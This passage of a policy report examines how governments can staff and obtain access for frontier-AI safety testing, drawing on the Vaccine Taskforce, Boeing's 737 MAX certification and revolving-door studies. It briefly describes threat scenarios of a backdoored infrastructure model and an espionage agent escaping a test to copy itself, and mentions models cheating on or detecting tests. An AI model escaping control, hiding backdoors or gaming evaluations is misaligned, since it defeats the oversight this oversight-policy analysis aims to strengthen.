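| Seconded national expert | Home employer pays the salary, the Commission an allowance | Up to four years, occasionally longer | Returns to the national government |
| Tour of duty | Government | Set by the contract | Needs a new job |
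| Private fellowship | Charity or other donor | One or two years | Often looks for a permanent policy job |
| Part-time panel | Government, usually per task | Two years, renewable, for the EU's AI panel | Has kept the main job throughout |

The parties should agree who owns the work before it starts. An employer normally owns what its employees produce, and a secondee may still be employed by the lending organisation. The agreement therefore has to give the government ownership of any test the secondee writes. It also has to state whether the secondee can publish the test or use it after returning to the lending organisation, although it can't stop the secondee from keeping the knowledge they gained.

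CAISSI brings in experts through several routes at once. In December 2025, when it was called CAISI, it invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs, guest researcher posts and joint projects with non-profits.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

In the spring of 2020, the British government had to buy Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Its Vaccine Taskforce began as a small team of civil servants in the business department who knew little about the drug industry. On 5 May the health secretary asked Kate Bingham to lead it. She was a venture capitalist who had invested in new medicines for about 30 years.

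Bingham accepted the next day, on conditions she lists in her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025): a clear mandate, a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and advance approval of all communications. There was no open competition for the post, and Bingham had been at university with the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The process resembled the patronage that Northcote and Trevelyan wanted to replace with open competition. The choice turned out well, but that is a poor reason to make appointments this way routinely.

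Bingham recruited the industry experts. Nick Elliott, a former soldier who had worked on defence projects, ran the Whitehall side and made sure the team followed the law and government procedures. Ministers approved the large contracts. Bingham found that officials had already asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the candidates. The Taskforce's own experts took over the work.

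These experts knew how often vaccines fail. Bingham heard that even a vaccine in clinical trials had only about a 15% chance of working. The Taskforce eventually signed contracts for seven vaccines. If each had an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one would work was about 68%. The department's press office wanted to advertise the total number of doses on order. Bingham thought this naive, because the Taskforce expected many of the vaccines to fail.

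By December the Taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, of whom about 80 (40%) came from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Britain gave its first Covid vaccination that month. Outsiders were only part of the reason for the speed. The department had also cut its investment committee's review of Taskforce proposals from four weeks to between seven and nine days, while still requiring a full business case. Without faster approvals, the government would probably have got much less out of the experts it brought in.

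The arrangement had weaknesses even while it was working. Bingham reported to the prime minister rather than to either of the departments involved. The official responsible for the Taskforce's performance started in June, but the government did not agree the details of the role until November. Bingham's team knew the industry well, but Public Health England, which ran ordinary vaccination programmes, complained that nobody on the senior boards had experience of delivering vaccines. Neither it nor the health service had regular senior representation until September.

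### What remained afterwards

Bingham left in December 2020, after a one-month extension. Her deputy, Clive Dix, took over. By her account, he never received a letter of engagement or the same authority, and he resigned. She also says civil servants then systematically removed people with industry links from the team. In June 2022 the government announced that the Taskforce would close, and three public bodies now share its remaining work, as an official confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

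Before leaving, Bingham and Dix wrote recommendations for keeping the Taskforce's abilities, including one for a permanent national vaccines agency. Elliott told Bingham that the department would not publish them because readers might mistake them for government policy. Dix told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Emerging diseases and learnings from covid-19* (2024) inquiry that he had seen "a complete demise" of the activities that made the Taskforce work.

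The UK Health Security Agency (2025), which absorbed part of the Taskforce, disagrees that a new agency is the answer. It says an emergency team with one aim and more than £5 billion was never a good model for peacetime, and points to its own vaccine centre, which has more than 200 scientists. The agency is defending its role and Dix is defending his record, so neither is neutral. But the agency itself says its successor unit is not the Taskforce under another name.

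Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, counted the Taskforce among the reasons for Britain's success with vaccines. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she recommended that a panel of pharmaceutical experts oversee preparations for the next pandemic, and warned against letting the country's abilities decline. Bingham has since ruled out returning. "They should have recruited somebody in-house to deal with it," she said, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'shouldn't be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says*.

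In 2023, ministers modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, but turned it into a lasting institute within months. That was probably the most useful change they made to the original design. A six-month appointment suited the finite job of buying the first vaccines, but AI companies make new claims with each new model, so the work of checking them has no obvious end.

### A reserve for emergencies

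In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that the United States prepare for a sudden need for AI experts. The plan describes seven emergencies that could happen within two to five years. In one, a hostile state has hidden a backdoor in a model that helps run essential infrastructure, and the operators can't switch the model off without cutting the service. In another, an AI agent built for espionage escapes from a test, copies itself across networks and looks for more computing power abroad. A third begins when hackers steal and release a model that is good at biological design.

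The plan sorts the necessary skills into eight groups:

- basic research on understanding and controlling models
- testing and attacking models
- the behaviour of several models interacting
- engineering and hardware, including how to shut a system down
- defence against attacks on models, such as theft or hidden backdoors
- security of the products built on models
- tracing contaminated or sensitive data
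- checking security controls against official standards

Most people with these skills work outside government, and the existing ways of bringing them in are too slow. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year, and only US citizens can get one. Each route also has its own limits. For example, outside consultants may not do work that regular employees already do.

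The plan's main proposal is a national reserve of experts from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would vet them in advance and train them together, then call them up for short periods, with job protection like that of military reservists. They would serve as "special government employees", a status that normally allows up to 130 days' work a year.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy prefers this to hiring hundreds of permanent specialists. Part-time experts would stay current because they would keep working at the frontier, and the government could call on different skills as threats changed. The institute also argues that a permanent staff of that size on competitive pay would be prohibitively expensive, but that overstates the problem. By IFP's method of costing a testing centre, which exaggerates the cost of higher pay, 300 people on $500,000 each would cost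 about $350 million a year. That is 35 times CAISI's budget, but not an impossible sum for national security. Federal pay ceilings are a more serious obstacle than the total cost.

A reserve would be worth having, but it would do little for the everyday job of checking safety claims. Reservists who meet for occasional exercises would struggle to maintain anything like the simulated network that AISI used to test Mythos Preview. According to the plan itself, permanent capacity is important, and employers may refuse to release their staff during a crisis, when they need them most. If the crisis involved a company's model, that company's staff would understand the model best, and the government would have to decide how far to trust them.

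### The EU's panel of sixty

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the EU AI Office and national authorities on testing methods, large-scale risks and which models should face the AI Act's stricter rules. Its members may also carry out evaluations for the Commission. The panel had held its first meeting by early August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

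The scientific panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that the AI Office doesn't have to act on. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model is powerful enough to come under the stricter rules. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on the independent website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the AI Office may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes, and the Commission may put the model under the stricter rules.

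An alert needs a majority of all members, which means 31 votes if every seat is full. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also lets the member leading a task request information from a company if a third of the panel (20 members) supports the request. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the few members working on that task may see confidential material, so most of the panel might have to vote on an alert without seeing all the evidence behind it.

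The payment rules could also discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A busy professor who suspects a problem would have to investigate it unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues. Some would do so, but the arrangement is poorly suited to a warning system.

The nationality rules narrow the choice of experts. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so at most 12 of the 60 members can come from elsewhere. Many of the people who know frontier models best work in the United States or Britain. The University of Cambridge names five current or former members of a single research centre among those appointed, which suggests that there are few independent AI experts.

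During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interests that might look like a conflict, including those of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final rule is more realistic but leaves gaps. It relies on disclosure for shareholdings, and its independence rules set no waiting period before a former member can join an AI company.

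Like the part-time doctors who advised Britain on medicines, the panel can judge a file that somebody else has prepared. It can't replace the AI Office's own staff, who have to obtain the file and notice what is missing from it.

### Shares, future jobs and secrets

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to see, and selling them can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth gave up his Anthropic stake for a six-month appointment. Shares in the company worth £1,000 at the start of 2023 could have been worth as much as £225,000 by May 2026, before accounting for dilution from any new shares.

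Bingham's case shows a cheaper remedy. She left several boards, and her investment firm agreed not to put money into Covid vaccine companies while she was at the Taskforce. A stock market fund it managed also stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left the Taskforce, at some risk to its investors. Similar restrictions might work for an adviser whose firm invests in many companies, but they would not help a researcher whose savings are mostly shares in one AI developer.

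Officials also have to keep track of these interests. By December 2020, 38 people at the Vaccine Taskforce had registered at least one conflict. Bingham recalls that, as far as she knew, nobody there was involved with a Covid vaccine company. Both statements can be true, since a registered conflict may be minor, but a team that recruits from industry should expect to register many conflicts.

A secondee who expects to go back has a conflict of interest that selling shares can't remove, because their home employer will decide on their next promotion. Japan's nuclear regulator has this problem with staff on loan from the organisations it oversees. The UK Health Security Agency raised a similar worry about short secondments from the drug industry, and warned that badly managed links with companies can make the public more suspicious of vaccines.

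A secondee from a frontier AI developer should stay away from every company's confidential models, not only their own employer's. Suppose Anthropic lent a researcher to AISI, and AISI assigned the researcher only to OpenAI's models. The researcher would see a competitor's unreleased work and might have a reason to judge it harshly, so OpenAI would be foolish to cooperate. Secondees could still do useful but limited work, such as building testing software or teaching permanent staff how a large training run works.

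Secrets can also leak from AISI to developers. A tester who leaves the institute for a developer may know which dangerous tasks it uses in its tests and how it scores them. The developer could then train a model to do well on those tasks without making it safer. A confidentiality agreement helps, but it is hard to prove that somebody used a remembered test question. The institute would do better to replace its most sensitive tests when someone who knows them joins a developer.

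A government could avoid most of these conflicts by refusing to appoint anyone who has worked for an AI company, but the pool of candidates would be tiny. Only a few companies train frontier models, and many academics who study them depend on those companies for access, grants or computing power. Past employment is a reason to question candidates and keep them away from certain files, but banning them would exclude many of the people who know where a company's evidence is likely to be weak.

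### What studies of the revolving door have found

The movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees is often called the revolving door. The evidence on its effects is mixed and comes from fields other than AI.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the effect was strongest when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited these patents less, which suggests that the examiners had let through weaker applications.

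Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tracked lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, probably because winning hard cases showed future employers how good they were. There was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

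*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) uses the published CVs of American bank regulators to track their careers. More people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. This is hard to reconcile with regulators going easy on banks in return for jobs. It fits better with people joining a regulator partly to learn rules that banks will later pay them to understand. But such people may come to prefer complicated rules, because these make their knowledge more valuable.

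None of these studies could assign careers at random, so people who planned to leave may have differed from their colleagues from the start. Still, they suggest that the effect of job prospects depends heavily on what future employers can see. An AI company looking for someone to attack its safeguards will want a tester who has broken other companies' safeguards, so the prospect of a job may encourage thorough work. A government should worry most about the future jobs of people who decide whether a company's overall risk is "low" or "very low", because few outsiders can tell whether that judgment was too generous, but the company will notice and may be grateful.

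### How many temporary staff a unit can absorb

Suppose a unit has 100 testers and loses 12.8% of its permanent staff each year, the rate at AISI's former department in 2025/26. If all 100 were permanent, it would need about 13 replacements a year. If half were on two-year terms, it would need about 31, even if nobody on those terms left early. The unit would have to vet and train each replacement, and it would lose some knowledge of earlier tests, and of what companies promised after them, whenever someone left.

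A unit can limit this loss by staggering secondments' end dates, pairing every secondee with a permanent colleague, and asking secondees to leave working software and notes as well as a report. The Vaccine Taskforce was less successful at this. Choosing Bingham's deputy, Dix, to succeed her was a promising start, but he did not receive the authority that had made the job workable.

Permanent staff should keep the test records, deal with the companies and write the final judgments. Temporary specialists are most useful for new problems the unit does not yet understand, and for telling it when its methods are out of date. AISI might sensibly borrow someone for a year to design a test for a new kind of AI agent. By the end of that year, at least two permanent employees should be able to run the test, explain its results to a minister and adapt it for the next model.

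## Outsourcing tests and delegating checks

Borrowed specialists at least work inside the government for a while, but when a government outsources a test, the specialists stay with another employer and officials get a report. When it delegates a check, that employer is often the company being checked. Either arrangement can work, but a lot depends on who chooses the checker and who pays.

If the government both outsources tests and delegates checks, the checker will want the government's next contract. That gives it a good reason to be thorough if officials can recognise thorough work. Officials who can't will tend to pick the lowest bid or the most polished report, and checkers will learn to supply those.

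If the AI company chooses and pays the checker, the checker can usually start sooner and see more of the product, but it wants the company's next contract. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, expect such auditors to be lenient for that reason. A company can also have a say in who checks it without paying them. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see anything confidential, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review.

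A neutral fund removes both ties, because companies pay into a common pot and someone else assigns the checkers. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those hired by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to the fund alone. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also much cheaper than repeating a test of a frontier model.

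### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" examined designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, and the FAA office that supervised it had roughly 45.

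The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had put larger engines on a 1960s design, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

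*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows how much the FAA did not know. Democratic staff wrote it, but they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and an authorized representative agreed to the plan.

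Some representatives asked the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating, but did not tell the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

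Not all of this broke the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and the people with the crucial knowledge could comply while keeping it inside the company. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A bigger FAA office would have helped, but perhaps less than the staff ratio suggests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, and that the offices certifying MCAS communicated badly with each other. Delegation alone can't explain the crashes either, because air travel had become much safer over the previous two decades, when the FAA also delegated a lot of work. The Huawei centre's testers were on the company's payroll too, but GCHQ supervised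 them closely and a board published what they found, whereas Boeing's representatives could raise a serious problem without anyone outside Boeing hearing of it.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each representative and assigns them advisers from its own staff. The law bans the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work. Before delegating checks on a critical new system, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

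Congress kept delegation; abolishing it would have required a far larger FAA. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against representatives, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The law can partly protect a company's employees from their managers, but it can't easily make them independent.

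### Why regulators defer

A regulator that learns about a product only from its maker will tend to defer to the maker, even if nobody behaves badly. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2014) describes the compromise over bank regulation after the 2007 financial crisis, which was to leave the banks' basic structure alone and give regulators more capacity to monitor them. That approach works only if regulators can understand what they are monitoring.

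*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a company. The company knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the company regulates itself. The agency and the company may also want different things. As the subject gets more complex, the outcome in the model moves closer to what the company wants.

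As a simpler illustration, suppose the company always proposes a rule three steps laxer than the one a fully informed regulator would choose, and the loss from any rule is the square of its distance from that ideal. Accepting the company's proposal then gives a loss of 3² = 9. If the regulator writes its own rule and typically misses the ideal by two steps, the loss is 2² = 4, so it should overrule the company. But if the technology becomes harder to understand and the typical miss grows to four steps, the loss from the regulator's own rule rises to 4² = 16, and the regulator does better to accept the company's proposal.

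Specialists who cut the typical miss to 2.5 steps would reduce the loss to 6.25, and the regulator could overrule the company again. A contractor might be more skilled but less neutral. If the contractor typically misses by one step and leans two steps towards the company, the loss is 1² + 2² = 5, which is lower than the in-house team's. If the contractor leans three steps, the loss is 10, and the government would do better to accept the company's proposal and save the fee. The government can therefore tolerate some bias in a very good contractor, but officials need a fair idea of how much there is.

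McCarty also finds that a company puts less effort into regulating itself if the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use that work against it. An AI developer might similarly run fewer safety tests if it expected a regulator to demand every result. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) reports a related effect in a model of bank regulation, in which monitoring leads banks to produce less information. A regulator could limit this by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that a company couldn't avoid bad results by not looking for them.

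In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach criticises the earlier version of McCarty's model for assuming that enough spending will buy accurate knowledge of a regulation's effects, and that companies fully understand the harm they cause to society. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because even developers don't fully understand their own models. A regulator that defers to developers therefore takes on their mistakes as well as their preferences.

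Pride, like complexity, can lead regulators to defer to the companies they oversee. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, presents a model in which banks produce arguments that regulators can't follow, and the regulators approve them to avoid admitting it. This is a real danger for a generalist six months into the post who is meeting a company's chief scientist.

None of this has to involve corruption. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use "capture" only when an industry deliberately and repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest, and they think people diagnose it far too readily. The House committee blamed capture for the 737 MAX. Its evidence is better than most because the 2013 plan for describing MCAS shows what Boeing's employees intended, but a regulator could be just as ineffective without any such plan.

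### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues looked at nine existing auditing systems, mostly American, to see when governments do the checking themselves. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Governments did more of this work when the risks were uncertain, when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, when checking was expensive, and when the information was sensitive. They also did more when a few companies dominated the industry, since fewer companies usually means fewer audits.

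The researchers scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including the rarity of the skills and the amount of public attention. They also estimated how many public staff worked on the audits and scaled those numbers to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The table shows the seven industries with staff estimates.

| What the auditors check | Average score | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
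|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near financial securities or above nuclear plants. The comparison shows what would follow from each view of how dangerous AI is, but not which view is right. Stein and colleagues think that if the risks are high and poorly understood, a country like the United States needs hundreds of public staff for AI audits.

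The scaled numbers are very rough, as the researchers acknowledge. The nuclear estimate multiplies 40 people by at least 31, so a small error in the original count becomes a large one. Revenue is also a poor guide to workload. If AI companies earned four times as much from the same number of models, the method based on aircraft would give a staff of 2,400 to 3,600, even though there would be no more models to test.

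A bigger weakness is that the study describes who does the checking, not whether it works. It classes aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, but the House committee found that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the same regulator's ability to oversee the company. A system can therefore be classed as public even when the company's staff do much of the work.

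The recommended split of AI oversight work between government and private auditors is still sensible. Government testers would handle the most sensitive work, such as testing whether a model can help with weapons or running tests that need access to its inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run standard tests through the same interface that customers use. The government would accredit these auditors and review their work.

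Supervising private auditors also suits a generalist civil service better than testing models does. Stein and colleagues found that regulators who supervise auditors can employ more generalists, because they assess the auditors and their procedures rather than the technology. This is probably fine for company accounts, where auditors have long-established standards to follow. It is riskier for AI, because a poor test can give misleading results even when auditors follow the procedure correctly.

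### The market for AI testers

Besides METR, outside testers of frontier models include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Faculty, a British company that also builds AI systems for clients. These organisations have skills that most governments lack, but there are few of them, and they often need developers' goodwill to get early access to models. A government may therefore hire the same testers the developer has already consulted.

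The EU AI Office buys some of its technical help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for work worth about €9 million, divided by type of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Dividing the work lets the office hire a biosecurity group for one job and hackers for another, but it also means the office needs staff who can judge several different kinds of report.

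The British government wants to build up the whole market for AI "assurance", meaning outside checks on AI systems. Its 2025 roadmap aimed to make the industry more professional, starting with a code of ethics and a description of the skills that checkers need. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It calculated that the industry could eventually be worth nearly £20 billion a year, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Much of that would presumably come from checking ordinary business software, such as a bank's lending model, so a large assurance industry could still contain very few people able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

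Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet them. Departments could then choose suppliers from a list. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would make it cheaper for new firms to start. But the proposal would widen AISI's job, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

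An accreditor can confirm that a firm employs qualified people, keeps proper records and discloses its clients. It is harder to confirm that the firm's tests find what they should, because the field has few agreed methods. One partial solution would be to plant a known fault in a model and see which firms find it. A firm that misses the fault three times should probably not do testing for a government.

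### A clearinghouse and a national laboratory

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a version of the neutral fund. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. They prefer this to direct government testing partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

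They overstate the problem when they write that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or their chosen vendors, since AISI and CAISI also test models. But their remedy addresses the right conflict of interest, because a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

The weak point is that joining the clearinghouse is voluntary. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, and if fees depended on membership, the clearinghouse would have a reason to please its members. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for every developer above a certain size. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it wouldn't fully escape the political pressure identified in the proposal. Still, a politician would find it harder to influence ten separate audit firms than one testing office.

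The other proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a research centre that the government funds but an outside organisation runs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, works this way. Its staff are not civil servants, so federal pay scales don't apply.

A small version of the AI laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal's model is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. This comparison overstates how many people an AI laboratory could employ on that budget. The institute's budget works out to about $186,000 per person for everything from salaries to computers. At the $456,000 per person that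 IFP estimated for an AI testing centre, $130 million would pay for about 285 people.

Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which is slow for AI. The government announced its plan for a national cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. Older centres have also had trouble with their sponsors. The Energy Department, for example, tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about its management, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. Some centres have also drifted beyond their original missions.

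A permanent laboratory would retain knowledge and staff better than a series of short contracts. It would also depend on one customer, which would reduce the temptation to please AI companies. The government would still need its own expertise. Federal rules require the sponsoring department to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the centre, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that an expanded CAISSI could provide this oversight.

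### What to buy and what to keep

Outsourcing makes most sense for skills a government needs only occasionally. If it needs an expert on a particular toxin for two months a year, it can pay a contractor double the normal rate and still spend only a third of what a permanent employee would cost. For work that continues all year, permanent staff are usually cheaper. The British government expects to save money by replacing its digital contractors with permanent staff.

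Contractors also help when too much work arrives at once. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If two companies released models in the same month and each needed tests for two threats, the government might need 48 testers, nearly half of AISI's technical staff. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts and agreeing the contracts in advance. This would help with planned tests as well as emergencies, though an AI company might want the same experts in the same month.

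The main drawback of outsourcing is that the contractor, rather than the government, learns from the work. If a contractor had built the simulated network that AISI used on Mythos Preview, AISI might have been left with a report on an old model and no way to test the new one. A contract should therefore give the government the test software, the full records and the right to hand both to a competing contractor. It should also stop the contractor from advising a developer on a model it is testing for the government. Even with these terms, officials won't know which approaches the contractor tried and abandoned unless they watch some of the work.

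A government needs to keep enough staff to decide what to test and what result would be worrying, preferably before the contractor starts. These staff must be able to rerun some of the tests and read the raw records. An official, not the contractor, should make the final judgment and be able to defend it when a company objects. Having someone argue against each report before the government accepts it would also help. The Tobin Project, the non-profit behind Carpenter and Moss's book, includes "devil's advocates" inside agencies in a list of safeguards against capture.

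The number of people this takes depends partly on how often they leave. Suppose a government keeps specialists for each of the four kinds of safety claim: dangerous abilities, safeguards, unintended aims and company procedures. Each specialist has a 12.8% chance of leaving in any year, the rate at AISI's former department, and replacements take two years to become useful. With one specialist per subject, the chance of losing every specialist in at least one subject within two years is about 67%. With two per subject it is 21%, and with three about 5%.

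Three specialists in each of the four subjects makes 12. The unit would also need a few engineers to rerun tests, someone to keep the models contained, and people to manage contracts and deal with companies, for a total of around 20. This is a rough minimum for buying tests well, and would not be enough to run a programme like AISI's. At IFP's estimate of $456,000 per person, the unit would cost about $9 million a year. CAISI gets $10 million, so it could just about afford to be an intelligent customer, but would have very little left to spend on tests.

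## Access to models and legal powers

Testers can't judge a model they aren't allowed to use. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), despite its skilled staff, could not check Anthropic's claims about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not shared it. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on developers to provide it voluntarily.

### What a tester can receive

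A tester's access to a model can range from an ordinary customer's to something close to an employee's. Each increase in access lets the tester check claims they couldn't check before.

| What the tester receives | What it adds | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the model | What any customer can see | That safeguards stop misuse |
| The model before release | Time to act on a bad result | The same claims, while the company can still fix or delay the model |
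| A version without safeguards | Abilities that refusals would hide | That the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Signs that it cheated or suspected a test | That it has no unintended aims |
| The numbers that make up the model | Experiments on its inner workings | That it has no unintended aims and isn't hiding abilities |
| Training information | What data went in and what behaviour the company rewarded | That training removed dangerous knowledge and did not simply teach the model to pass tests |
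| Internal records | Unpublished results and monitoring logs | That the company follows its procedures and reported its results fairly |
| Interviews with staff | Things nobody wrote down | The same claims, and where to look next |

A version without safeguards is probably the most useful addition for testing dangerous abilities. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in the summer of 2026, it used a version without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. Suppose such a version completes 60 out of 100 dangerous tasks and the public version completes three. The safeguards stop 95% of what testers could otherwise get the model to do. A tester with only the public version couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the safeguards were good. The difference would matter a great deal if somebody stole the model or bypassed the safeguards.

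Government testers have much better access for checking models' abilities than their aims, because AISI gets no information about how companies train their top models. METR saw more in its pilot with four companies, but only because all four agreed to take part.

Companies have some good reasons to refuse to give governments copies of their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, as saying that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A government that kept its own copies would give thieves another place to steal them from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry about storing sensitive details of models on US government systems. Testers can avoid holding a copy by using the model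 on the company's computers, but the company may then be able to see their questions.

### A month without Mythos 5.1

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier (Press Association, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, AJ Bell).

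On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official confirmed it the next day. The Americans wanted to secure their own systems first. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

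On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the two companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters reported the change the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

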